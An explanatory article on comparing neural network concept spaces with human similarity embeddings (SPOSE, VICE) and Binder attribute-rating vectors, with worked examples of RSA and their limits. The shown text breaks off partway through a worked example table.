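# Comparing neural network concept spaces with human similarity and attribute embeddings: SPOSE, Binder vectors and what their agreement shows

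## Concepts as points in a space, and how two spaces are compared

Researchers compare a neural network's concepts with people's to find out whether the two are organised alike. People judge dogs to be more like cats than like hammers, but a network may not represent them this way even if it always tells a dog from a hammer. To measure this, researchers represent each concept as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point. Similar concepts then lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. A set of such vectors, one per concept, is a concept space.

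The most familiar concept spaces are built from text. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that in such a space, the vector for "cat" points in nearly the same direction as the vector for "kitten" and in a very different direction from the one for "truck". These vectors are called word embeddings. A program such as fastText computes them from which words appear near each other in large bodies of text, without using any pictures or objects.

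A single number in such a vector doesn't have to mean anything. If you run the same program twice from different random starts, the vector for "cat" will point in two different directions, but its relations to the other words will be much the same. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the information lies in those relations. According to the survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), the psychologists Shepard and Chipman had already used this idea in 1970, when they compared two sets of relations among the same objects and so did not need to match the descriptions of the objects themselves.

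### What a human space is for

Interpretability researchers, who study what a network has learned from the numbers inside it, use human spaces partly to label a network's dimensions. If a network dimension correlates across hundreds of objects with a human dimension named "food", that is some reason to read it as a food dimension. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) label the dimensions of their network, CATS Net, this way in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. Without a human space, people have to label the dimensions by looking at images. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, by Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), twelve people studied a grid of thirty images for each dimension, ordered from the highest-scoring down, and wrote up to five labels. Such labels can mislead, as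 with one dimension that looked like "animal" from its top images but also had high values for cages and mesh.

The other use is as a test, which accuracy cannot replace. A one-hot code, in which each category's vector has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, tells a thousand categories apart perfectly but puts every pair at the same distance, so a dog is as far from a cat as from a hammer.

### Where the vectors come from

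"The network's concept space" is a looser phrase than it sounds, because researchers get vectors out of a model in three ways.

Researchers can read off a network's internal activations, the values that the units in a layer take when an image or a word goes in. VGG-16, the image classifier that Mahner and colleagues studied, produces 4,096 such values per image in its second-to-last layer. Researchers have to choose which layer to use. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, a 2023 paper, uses the second-to-last layer for image classifiers because earlier work had found it closest to human behaviour. An activation belongs to a particular image, whereas the human data usually concern the object in general; Mahner and colleagues used thirteen images for each of 1,854 objects.

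A network can also take the concept as an input. CATS Net takes an image and a vector of twenty numbers that represents a category, and classifies the image as belonging to that category or not. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the category vectors, using the same error signal for both. After training, each category has one vector, which researchers can read without giving the network an image. Guo and colleagues also replaced the learned vectors with fastText embeddings reduced to twenty numbers.

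The third way uses only the model's answers, so it works without access to the model's internals. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 an odd-one-out task, in which the model picks which of three objects is least like the other two. They collected about 4.7 million answers from each model and fitted vectors that predict them. With open models, they could also compare the object similarities derived from answers with those derived from the model's internal features. Over 48 objects, the two sets of similarities correlated at 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images. One model can therefore have two rather different concept spaces, and a finding about its answers may not hold for its activations.

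The numbers in human embeddings come from people's similarity choices or attribute ratings. SPOSE (Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding) fits vectors to people's odd-one-out choices; *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a version with 49 numbers per object. Nobody chooses the dimensions in advance, and people name them afterwards. The same paper notes that the vectors hold only what people needed for the task, which is much less than they know about any object.

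To build a space from ratings, researchers first name a set of attributes, and people then score each word on every one. The Binder attributes are 65 such scales, including colour, sound, harm and time. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) uses similar ratings to compare models with people on 4,442 words, across dimensions that include emotional, sensory and motor ones. A space built from ratings may include an attribute that never affects a similarity choice, and it may lack one that often does, so there is no reason to expect the two human references to agree completely.

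### From vectors to a correlation

In this invented example, a network represents each of four objects with three numbers, and human data represent each with five. The five human dimensions can be read as animal, furry, metal, tool and outdoors.

| Object | Network vector | Human vector |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 0, 0, 1 |
| dog | 4, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0, 2 |
| hammer | 0, 1, 5 | 0, 0, 4, 5, 1 |
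| truck | 1, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 5, 1, 4 |

We can't sensibly subtract a list of three numbers from a list of five, but we can compare the distances between objects within each space. A common measure is the Pearson distance, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between two vectors. For the network's cat and dog, we first subtract each vector's mean, which is 2 in both cases, to get (3, −1, −2) and (2, 0, −2). We then multiply these entry by entry and add the products to get 6 + 0 + 4 = 10. Dividing by the product of these two vectors' lengths, √14 × √8, or about 10.58, gives r = 0.94 and a distance of 0.06.

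The Pearson distance between two vectors ranges from 0, when they are perfectly correlated, to 2, when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Adding the same amount to every entry of a vector does not change the distance, so it leaves out the overall level of activity, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) note in *Representational geometry*. Other researchers use straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and the choice of measure can change the result.

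Four objects make six pairs:

| Pair | Network distance | Rank | Human distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.06 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| hammer–truck | 0.07 | 2 | 0.59 | 2 |
| cat–truck | 1.50 | 3 | 1.73 | 4 |
| dog–truck | 1.76 | 4 | 1.60 | 3 |
| cat–hammer | 1.79 | 5 | 1.86 | 5 |
| dog–hammer | 1.94 | 6 | 1.90 | 6 |

Researchers usually put these distances in a square table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with a row and a column for every object. The diagonal is all zeros because every object is at zero distance from itself. The two halves on either side of it mirror each other, so one half is enough. Some papers tabulate similarities instead, which makes no essential difference.

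Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, compares two spaces by correlating their RDMs. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out, this avoids having to decide which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other. The correlation is often Spearman's, which uses the ranks of the distances instead of their values. With n pairs and no ties, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the example, only cat–truck and dog–truck swap ranks, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

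Hammer and truck are eight times as far apart in the human space as in the network's, but this does not affect ρ because the pair ranks second in both lists. Ranks are used because distances between activations and distances from human judgements have no common scale. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend them when a linear relation between the two sets of distances can't be assumed. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* gives a similar reason for using Spearman's correlation on judgements from different sources. Real comparisons differ from this toy example mostly in size. Guo and colleagues compared 332 concepts, which make 54,946 pairs.

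### Geometry, dimensions, choices and prediction

A high ρ means that two spaces have a similar overall geometry, with broadly the same concepts close together and the same ones far apart. Two spaces can also be compared by whether they have the same dimensions, whether they lead to the same choices, or whether one can be calculated from the other. Even in very small examples, two spaces can agree in one of these ways but not in another.

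In a space with two dimensions, animal and size, an elephant might be at (1, 1), a mouse at (1, −1), a truck at (−1, 1) and a toy car at (−1, −1). Rotating all four points clockwise by 45 degrees about the origin moves the elephant to (1.41, 0), the mouse to (0, −1.41), the truck to (0, 1.41) and the toy car to (−1.41, 0). The distances between the points stay the same, so the geometry is identical. But the first dimension now runs from elephant to toy car and the second from truck to mouse, and neither is animal or size. The highest correlation between an old dimension and a new one is 0.71.

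In an odd-one-out task, the odd object is the one outside the closest pair. Both spaces in the tables give the same answer for all four possible trios of cat, dog, hammer and truck. Swapping the hammer's five human numbers with the truck's leaves all four answers unchanged, since cat and dog are still the closest pair, with hammer and truck next. But the rank correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.49. Two spaces can therefore agree on every choice while agreeing only moderately on geometry, at least for so small a set of objects.

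Sucholutsky and colleagues describe one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another that does the reverse. The two would count as identical under linear regression, which predicts each number in one space as a weighted sum of the numbers in the other, because both signals are present in both systems. They would be very dissimilar under RSA, because distances in the first system depend almost wholly on A, while distances in the second depend almost wholly on B. Prediction can also work in only one direction, since a space that holds colour and size can predict one that holds colour alone, but not the other way round.

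These discrepancies also occur in real systems. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that researchers typically rely on one measure, although different measures can lead to conflicting conclusions about which systems are alike. When Mahner and colleagues compared VGG-16 with people, the two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. That correlation alone does not show that the best-matched single dimensions reached 0.80 while the rest were lower, or that in a sizable share of odd-one-out trials the network and the people made the same choice based on different dimensions.

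Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the task a network performs need not fix its geometry. Their main case is a linear network with two layers of weights, where the first layer turns an input into a hidden vector and the second turns the hidden vector into an output. Multiplying all the weights into one hidden unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten leaves every output the same, but that unit now dominates the distances between hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues work out the full set of such changes and find that the hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement. They also took a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations for 1,024 images until together they formed a picture of two elephants, while its predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. Two networks can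 also share a hidden geometry but differ in what a later layer does with it.

How much this matters for an ordinary network is less clear. Producing the elephants took a special optimisation procedure, and Braun and colleagues also prove that when a linear network's output is as robust as possible to noise in its weights, the task determines its geometry. Ordinary training may well favour such solutions. RSA can track function if it does, but unless someone has checked, a high score is weak evidence of shared function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds to the concern by showing that, given enough spare units, networks that compute entirely different functions can approach the same limits of similarity to a fixed reference, such as a set of brain recordings.

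*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but its criterion for representational similarity is much stricter than a rank correlation between two RDMs. It counts two representations as similar only if they are alike for the task of reconstructing the whole input, which means they are also alike for any coarser task that depends on the input. Even under this definition, functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can do the same task while discarding different details of the input.

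## How SPOSE turns odd-one-out choices into dimensions

Zheng, Pereira, Baker and Hebart introduced SPOSE in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* and published a longer account of the 49-dimension version in 2020. Hebart, Contier and colleagues followed with a 66-dimension version in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023). Both versions use the same objects and nearly the same procedure.

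### Objects, photographs and choices

The objects come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete object concepts with names in American English. They include animals, tools, vehicles, food, body parts, and substances such as sand and grass. The database holds 26,107 photographs, at least twelve for each concept, but the odd-one-out experiment used only one per concept.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On each trial, a worker saw three photographs side by side, without captions, and clicked on the odd one out. Workers were told to focus on the object in each photograph, but not how to decide which was the odd one out. They were paid ten cents for each set of twenty trials and typically took just under three seconds per choice.

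With so little instruction, people can choose differently for equally good reasons. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, in *From fluffy to valuable*, gives the example of a koala, a doormat and a pretzel. Some people may pick the koala because it is alive, others the pretzel because koalas and doormats are fluffy, and others the doormat because of its material. The third object also affects which property matters. Zheng and colleagues point out that people may group a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since tomatoes and milk are both food, but perhaps not when it is wine, which has more in common with milk. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato might go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because you can throw either. Over many triplets, each object appears in a variety of contexts.

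The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to collect. The 2020 version used 1.46 million choices from nearly 5,500 people, covering 0.14% of the total. For the 2023 version, Hebart and colleagues collected 5.5 million choices and excluded the 15% that came from workers who answered too fast, gave suspiciously repetitive answers or reported more than three different ages. That left 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. Each pair of objects appeared together in about eight triplets on average.

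### From choices to vectors

Fitting begins with a vector of 90 random numbers for every object. The model takes the similarity of two objects to be the dot product of their vectors: multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the products. If x_if is the value of object i on dimension f, then

S_ij = Σ_f x_if · x_jf

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two dimensions and three objects:

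| Object | Animal | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| beetle | 1 | 1 |
| bison | 2 | 1 |
| wheelbarrow | 0 | 1 |

The similarity between beetle and bison is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Wheelbarrow has a similarity of 1 to each of them, because it shares only the outdoors dimension with them.

To predict a choice, the model needs a probability for each of the three pairs that a person could leave together. It uses a softmax, which raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the total:

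P(i and j together) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

For similarities of 3, 1 and 1, the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 25.52. The first pair's probability is 20.09 / 25.52, or about 0.79, and the other two pairs have probabilities of about 0.11 each. The model therefore predicts that 79% of people will pick the wheelbarrow as the odd one out.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the similarities. The outdoors dimension adds 1 to all three pairs, so removing it would leave similarities of 2, 0 and 0 and the same probabilities. This is also how the third object provides the context for comparing the other two. If a lion with the same values as the bison replaces the wheelbarrow, the bison and lion have a similarity of 5, while the beetle has a similarity of 3 to each. The beetle is now the odd one out with a probability of 0.79,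 although its similarity to the bison hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues also tried distances between vectors instead of dot products, and the predictions were slightly worse.

An optimisation program then adjusts all the vectors to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If someone picks the wheelbarrow in the first triplet, the log-likelihood changes by log 0.79, or −0.24. If someone picks the beetle, it changes by −2.24, so a choice that the model thought unlikely costs much more. The program minimises

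−Σ_t log P_t + λ Σ_i Σ_f x_if, where every x_if ≥ 0

Here P_t is the probability the model gives to the pair that the person left together in triplet t. The formula in the original paper lacks the first minus sign, without which the program would make people's choices as improbable as possible. The second term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the values of all the objects, multiplied by a constant, λ.

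Negative values would make the dimensions harder to interpret. Two objects with −1 on "animal" would count as more similar because neither is an animal, since −1 × −1 = 1. With non-negative values, only properties that both objects have can make them more similar. The constraint also helps to fix the axes. Rotating the vectors leaves their dot products unchanged, so people's choices alone cannot determine the axes. But rotating sparse, non-negative vectors will usually make some values negative, which the constraint forbids, or spread them over more dimensions, which raises the sparsity penalty.

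The penalty also merges dimensions that are nearly the same. Suppose every object in a group has a value of 1 on two identical dimensions. These dimensions add 1 + 1 = 2 to the similarity of any two objects in the group, and the penalty for each object is 2λ. A single dimension with a value of √2 adds the same similarity, since √2 × √2 = 2, but the penalty for each object is only 1.41λ. A penalty on the squares of the values would not encourage merging, because it would be 2λ in both cases.

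If the penalty's strength, λ, is too small, the vectors fit noise in the data, and if it is too large, they lose real structure. Zheng and colleagues fitted the model to 90% of the triplets with values of λ from 0.0070 to 0.0100, and kept 0.008 because it best predicted the other 10%. They settled the number of dimensions after training, when many of the original 90 had shrunk almost to nothing. They dropped those with an average value below 0.02 per object, which left 49. For the later version, Hebart and colleagues dropped any dimension on which every object had a value below 0.1, which left 66.

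### The dimensions and their names

Most objects have a value of zero on most dimensions. In the 49-dimension version, the median object has non-zero values on 14 dimensions, and no object has more than 29. *How the mind sees the world* (Riesenhuber, 2020), a commentary on the 2020 paper, reports that six to eleven dimensions per object are enough for 95–99% of the model's performance.

The number of dimensions depends on the amount of data. Before collecting the larger dataset, Hebart and colleagues fitted the model to growing portions of the first one and extrapolated the curve. They predicted about 66.5 dimensions for 4.5 to 5 million choices, and a limit of about 67.5 however many choices they collected. The prediction for the larger dataset was right, though the confidence interval for the limit ran from 62 to 75. Some of the new dimensions came from old ones that split. For example,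 one mixed dimension became "plant-related" and "green". Others were narrower, such as "dessert" alongside "food". So 49 was not the number of dimensions people use to judge objects, and 66 may not be either, because it also depends on the objects, the penalty and the pruning rule.

Training from a different random start gives somewhat different dimensions. When Zheng and colleagues ran the model eleven more times, it ended with between 47 and 50 dimensions. Between any two runs, they could match about 39 dimensions with a correlation of at least 0.8, so roughly a fifth of the dimensions in one run had no close counterpart in the other. For the 66-dimension version, Hebart and colleagues ran the procedure 72 times. They paired each dimension of a run with the most similar one in each of the other runs, averaged the correlations, and published the run with the highest overall score. The published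 set is therefore the most typical of the 72, but its dimensions still differ in reproducibility, and one with low reproducibility is a poor basis for a claim about a network.

Zheng and colleagues checked whether the dimensions had a recognisable meaning by predicting them from features that other people had listed for the same objects, such as "made of metal" or "is red". For 496 objects, the median correlation between a dimension's actual and predicted values was 0.58. Four dimensions corresponded closely to being an animal, being made of metal, being made of wood and being red.

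For the 2020 paper, participants named the dimensions, and Riesenhuber reports that most of the names were very consistent. In another test, participants saw example images from the high and low ends of a dimension, without a name, and rated objects along it. The ratings could predict how similar people found pairs of those objects, which suggests that people can see what a dimension stands for and that it matters to their judgements. The names of the 66 dimensions are less well supported because one of the researchers, Hebart, assigned them all by looking at the images, although his earlier names for the 49 dimensions had mostly agreed with the participants'.

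### How well the vectors predict choices

People often disagree about the odd one out, so no model can predict every choice. If 15 out of 25 people pick the koala, the best a model can do is always answer "koala", which is right 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, researchers show the same triplets to many people, find the share who made the most common choice in each, and average these shares. The estimate is slightly too high because chance can inflate the share of the most common choice in a small sample.

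| | 49 dimensions | 66 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Choices collected | 1.46 million | 4.70 million |
| Accuracy on held-out choices | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 68.9% | 68.7% and 67.7% (two sets of triplets) |

These figures are from Hebart and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues had earlier measured an accuracy of 63.7% against a ceiling of 67.3%, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives a ceiling of 67.2% for the same task. By any of these figures, the vectors' accuracy is close to nine tenths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

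A harder test used 48 objects, each from a different category. Zheng and colleagues collected two or three answers for each of the 17,296 triplets that these objects can form, and retrained the model without any triplet that contained two or more of them. The model's predictions for the 48 objects therefore depended on how each had been compared with other objects. It predicted 59.2% of the choices correctly. The best vectors derived from text, which had no training on the task, predicted 42.5%.

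The researchers also measured the similarity of each pair of objects by how often people left the two together. The model's predicted similarities had a correlation of 0.90 with these measurements, compared with 0.39 for the best text vectors. A model can score much better on similarities than on single choices because each similarity averages about 115 answers, which cancels out much of the disagreement among them. A model that gets 64% of single choices right can therefore be as good as one whose similarities have a correlation of 0.90.

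Tripling the data did not raise the accuracy on random triplets, but it did help with finer distinctions. If one object in ten were an animal, only one random triplet in a thousand would contain three animals, so the smaller dataset held little information about how animals differ. Zheng and colleagues had found a sign of this when they used the vectors to predict how typical an object is of its category. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.69 for weapons and 0.62 for vegetables, but at −0.14 for animals, which was not significantly different from zero. Hebart and colleagues compared the two versions on eight sets of similarity ratings within categories such as animals, fruit and furniture. The 66-dimension version did better on seven of them, with an average gain in correlation of 0.04.

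### What VICE changes

VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings), a 2022 successor to SPOSE, keeps the triplets, dot products and softmax but fits the vectors differently. SPOSE's sparsity penalty amounts to a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are likely. Under this prior, values near zero are the most likely, and larger values are steadily less so. The penalty therefore pushes large values toward zero as strongly as small ones. VICE uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow bell curve around zero with a wide one. The narrow curve covers objects that lack a property, and the wide one allows objects that have it to take large values with little penalty.

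SPOSE gives each object a single number on each dimension, whereas VICE gives a bell curve whose spread shows how certain the value is. VICE uses this spread to keep only the dimensions on which enough objects have values reliably above zero, so researchers don't have to pick a cut-off such as 0.02 or 0.1 by eye. Zheng and colleagues trained SPOSE for a fixed 1,000 passes through the data, but VICE stops training once the number of dimensions has held steady for a long stretch.

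VICE predicts choices about as well as SPOSE when data is plentiful and better when it is scarce, and its dimensions vary less from one random start to the next. It is also useful for sorting triplets by the property that sets the odd object apart, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* uses it this way to examine where networks go wrong. But most of SPOSE's limits as a picture of human concepts come from the choices and the dot products, and VICE uses both.

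### What the construction fixes in advance

THINGS contains only concrete objects, so the SPOSE dimensions derived from it could not include one for justice or for Tuesday. The method also works with other items. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied it to 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials and got 36 dimensions, including "green" and "repetitive". The paper also notes that the choice of materials affects how prominent a dimension becomes, and the same must be true of objects.

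Because each concept has one photograph, SPOSE cannot separate what people know about an object from how it looks in that picture. If the only photograph of a cup shows a red one, the cup may get a high value for red. Researchers can now predict values for other photographs from a network's activations. To measure how much the pictures matter, Stoinski, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns*, collected 1.3 million odd-one-out choices among 1,388 nouns and derived 50 dimensions from them. The similarities from words correlated at 0.83 with those from images, so most of the structure remains without pictures. But the few visual dimensions derived from words described shape, and none captured colour or texture. The similarities from a network that learns only from text may therefore differ from SPOSE's on colour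 and still closely match those of people who read the objects' names.

SPOSE also pools everyone's choices, and some evidence suggests this hides real differences between people. Hebart and colleagues showed some workers the same triplets twice within a session, and these workers repeated their own choice 86% of the time. Different people agreed with the most common choice only 67–69% of the time. The 86% is probably too high, because workers saw only 16 to 20 other triplets between the two showings and may have remembered their answers. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the apparent noise in the pooled data comes from people consistently weighing properties differently. A model given each worker's identity might therefore exceed the usual noise ceiling. SPOSE's vectors describe an average over workers and may not exactly match how any one person's concepts are arranged.

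The odd-one-out task also doesn't tell participants in what respect the objects should be similar. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* gave three groups the same 190 objects but different instructions. One group judged the objects by how they look, another by what they are for and similar attributes, and the third by where you would find them, which produced three separate spaces. SPOSE produces a single space that mixes such criteria in proportions that depend on what came to mind during a three-second choice, and another task might mix them differently. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compares the odd-one-out task with seven others, including pairwise ratings and pile sorting, because little was known about whether they all measure the same thing.

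Finally, a property influences the vectors far more when many objects share it. If 200 objects share a property, they form 19,900 pairs, and at about eight triplets per pair, about 159,000 triplets contain two of these objects. If only ten objects share a property, they form 45 pairs, which appear in about 360 triplets. A separate dimension for the rarer property would improve the fit only slightly, so the penalty may well remove that dimension, even if the property is obvious to anyone who looks at the ten objects.

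Among the dimensions that remain, the dot product gives more weight to those with large values. Two objects that both have a 2 on some dimension gain 4 in similarity from it, while two that both have 0.5 gain only 0.25. So a few strong dimensions can account for most of a similarity table, and a weak one may have little effect on it. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulations with dimensions taken from SPOSE. When they correlated a table for one property with the full similarity table, as in RSA, they often failed to detect properties that contributed little to the full table. They detected more of these properties by first breaking the full table down into dimensions and testing each property against the dimension that matched it best.

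## How Binder vectors are built from attribute ratings

SPOSE derives its dimensions from people's choices, whereas Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, first chose 65 kinds of experience as attributes and then had people rate each word on all of them. The average ratings form the word's rated Binder vector, which has 65 values from 0 to 6.

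### Choosing the attributes

Psychologists often describe concepts with features that people list, such as wings, feathers and a beak for "bird". Binder and colleagues object that a feather is itself a concept with features, so this kind of analysis never reaches basic components. The brain also has fairly specialised systems for colour, movement and faces but none dedicated to feathers, and a list of such systems can be short.

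Each attribute on the list had to be a kind of experience that could contribute to learning a concept. It also had to have a probable brain system of its own, large enough to show up in scans of living people. The evidence for such a system is stronger for some attributes than for others. The researchers included four temporal attributes and six basic emotions, although they acknowledge that the brain basis of temporal information is not yet clear and that emotions do not correspond one-to-one to brain regions.

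| Domain | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Vision (15) | vision, colour, bright, dark, pattern, shape, complexity, large, small, face, body, motion, biomotion, fast, slow |
| Somatic (5) | touch, temperature, texture, weight, pain |
| Audition (7) | audition, loud, low, high, sound, music, speech |
| Gustation (1) | taste |
| Olfaction (1) | smell |
| Motor (4) | head, upper limb, lower limb, practice |
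| Spatial (7) | landmark, path, scene, near, toward, away, number |
| Temporal (4) | time, duration, long, short |
| Causal (2) | caused, consequential |
| Social (4) | social, human, communication, self |
| Cognition (1) | cognition |
| Emotion (10) | benefit, harm, pleasant, unpleasant, happy, sad, angry, disgusted, fearful, surprised |
| Drive (2) | drive, needs |
| Attention (2) | attention, arousal |

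Some attribute names are not obvious. "Head" covers actions with the face, mouth or tongue, "toward" covers movement toward or into you, and "practice" covers your own experience using the object.

Many attributes record how much a property matters to a concept but not which value it takes. "Lemon" and "coffee" should both score high on colour, although one is yellow and the other brown. Colour has a single attribute partly because neurons that prefer different colours lie too close together for a scanner to separate them. Temperature likewise covers both hot and cold, but other opposites, such as bright and dark or pleasant and unpleasant, have separate attributes.

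### Collecting the ratings

The 535 words consist of 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives. Of the nouns, 275 name concrete things, including people and places, and 60 name events, such as "funeral" and "tornado". The other 99 are abstract, such as "law", "envy" and "summer".

The raters were 1,743 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They needed a US address and a record of at least 10,000 completed jobs with 99% accepted. In each session, a worker saw one word, with a sentence showing its intended sense, and rated it on every attribute. Every question about a noun began "To what degree do you think of this thing as", and the colour question continued "having a characteristic or defining color?" Each question came with one example word that would get a high rating and one that might get a medium rating. Workers answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very much").

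Many of the questions make no sense for a given word. The instructions gave the example of asking whether a shoe is an event with a predictable duration, and told workers to answer such questions with 0 or "Not Applicable". The researchers later changed every "Not Applicable" to 0, so a 0 can mean either that the attribute is absent or that it could never apply. Workers answered two questions about each of temperature, texture and weight, such as one about hot and one about cold, and the vector includes only the higher rating.

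To find careless workers, the researchers correlated the ratings from each session with the average ratings for the same word. They rejected about 7% of the 16,373 sessions because their correlations were below 0.5. This left an average of 28.6 sets of ratings per word, and at least 17 for every word. The remaining sets had an average correlation of 0.785 with their word's mean. This somewhat overstates agreement, since the screening had removed the lowest correlations and each set also contributed to the mean.

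The questions and ratings can be downloaded from the Medical College of Wisconsin's *Brain-Based Semantic Representations* page. The table has a few gaps because the researchers did not ask about *complexity* for verbs, or about *practice* and *caused* for adjectives. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) leaves out three attributes with missing values and one duplicate word, so it uses 534 words with 62 values each.

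Binder and colleagues chart the vectors of three words. "Egg" scores higher than "bicycle" on taste, smell and small, while "bicycle" scores higher on motion, lower limb and path. "Agreement" is low on nearly all the sensory attributes but high on social, communication and benefit. For exact numbers, Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2023), in *Collecting and Predicting Neurocognitive Norms for Mandarin Chinese*, give some of the average ratings from their Mandarin version of the study:

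| Attribute | "Apartment" | "Apricot" |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5.56 | 4.24 |
| Bright | 3.82 | 4.06 |
| Cognition | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| Benefit | 4.60 | 3.34 |

For the cognition attribute, raters in the English study judged whether the thing a noun names is a form of mental activity or a function of the mind. You would expect everyone to give an apricot 0, so its average of 1.34 suggests that low values contain a good deal of noise.

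### Testing the vectors

Binder and colleagues checked whether words from the same category have similar vectors. They used a clustering program set to produce 28 groups, close to the number of categories they had in mind. All 30 animals ended up in one group. All 20 musical instruments ended up in another, along with "megaphone", "television" and "cellphone". Thirteen of the 14 body parts formed a group, while "hair" joined the tools and furniture. The program did not separate edible plants from manufactured foods.

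A finer analysis paired "horse" with "camel", the only two animals in the set that people ride. No attribute measures riding, but both score higher than the other animals on the attributes "lower limb" and "benefit". So the vectors can capture some properties that raters weren't asked about.

The researchers also compared the rating vectors with vectors from latent semantic analysis, an older way of computing word vectors from text. They measured how much more similar each of the 434 nouns was to nouns in its own category than to other nouns. The average gap was 2.64 standard deviations for the ratings and 1.09 for the text vectors. The test somewhat favours the ratings, because attributes such as music and body are close to being category names.

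None of these tests used people's judgements of similarity, so the results show that the vectors reflect categories, but not that the distances between them match how similar people find two words. Binder and colleagues say that comparisons with such judgements are still necessary. SPOSE has more direct support, because researchers tested its predictions against similarities measured from people's choices.

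### How the design differs from SPOSE

The researchers chose the attributes in advance, so a Binder vector cannot reveal a dimension they did not think of. For example, Binder and colleagues doubt that their attributes can capture the sense in which animals, plants and electrical connectors can all be male or female. But each dimension corresponds to a question that people answered, so nobody has to guess its meaning from a set of images.

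The two spaces also represent colour differently. SPOSE has separate dimensions for red and green, whereas Binder's single colour attribute cannot distinguish a red object from a green one. The nearest neighbours of "blue" in the Binder space are "green", "yellow", "black" and "white".

Binder's raters saw words instead of photographs, which avoids SPOSE's problem of one picture standing for a whole concept. Using words also makes it possible to include verbs and abstract nouns, but this leaves fewer objects to compare. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) reports that only 155 of the concepts are also in THINGS.

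The most important difference for comparing spaces is that Binder's ratings do not show how much each attribute matters to similarity. They show that taste matters more to "egg" than to "bicycle", but not whether a difference in taste should count for more than a difference in loudness. Binder and colleagues discuss the well-known puzzle of why a zebra is not similar to a barber pole, even though both have stripes. They answer that the two differ on many other attributes, such as biological motion and body parts. This explanation works for zebras, but it relies on adding up all the attributes without accounting for how much people care about each.

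The right weights may also vary with the situation. A piano is more like a couch when you have to move it, and more like a guitar when you are listening to it. The original ratings give each word one vector for all contexts. *How the Brain Dynamically Constructs Sentence-Level Meanings From Word-Level Features* (Aguirre-Celis and Miikkulainen, 2022) uses brain scans of people reading sentences to estimate how a word's attribute values change with context.

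### Counting the same difference several times

Because many of the attributes overlap, adding them up with equal weight matters more than it would if they were independent. Binder and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of variables behind a set of correlated ones. Sixteen factors accounted for 81% of the variation among nouns and verbs. One factor combines audition, loud, low, high, sound and music. Another combines taste, smell, head and toward, and seems to represent eating and drinking.

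They also measured the overlap between pairs of attributes with mutual information, scaled from 0 for independent attributes to 1 for identical ones. The average was only 0.049, although pleasant and happy reached 0.643. But they calculated this from individual ratings, where noise can hide some of the overlap, while researchers compare spaces using average ratings. In *An fMRI Dataset for Concept Representation with Semantic Feature Annotations*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) left out 13 of Binder's attributes because, in average ratings of 672 Chinese words, each correlated above 0.8 with at least one other.

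To see the effect on distances, imagine a wooden block, a harmonica and a chocolate bar of the same size and shape. They have these invented ratings and are equal on everything else:

| Attributes | Block | Harmonica | Chocolate bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audition, loud, low, high, sound, music (each) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Taste, smell (each) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

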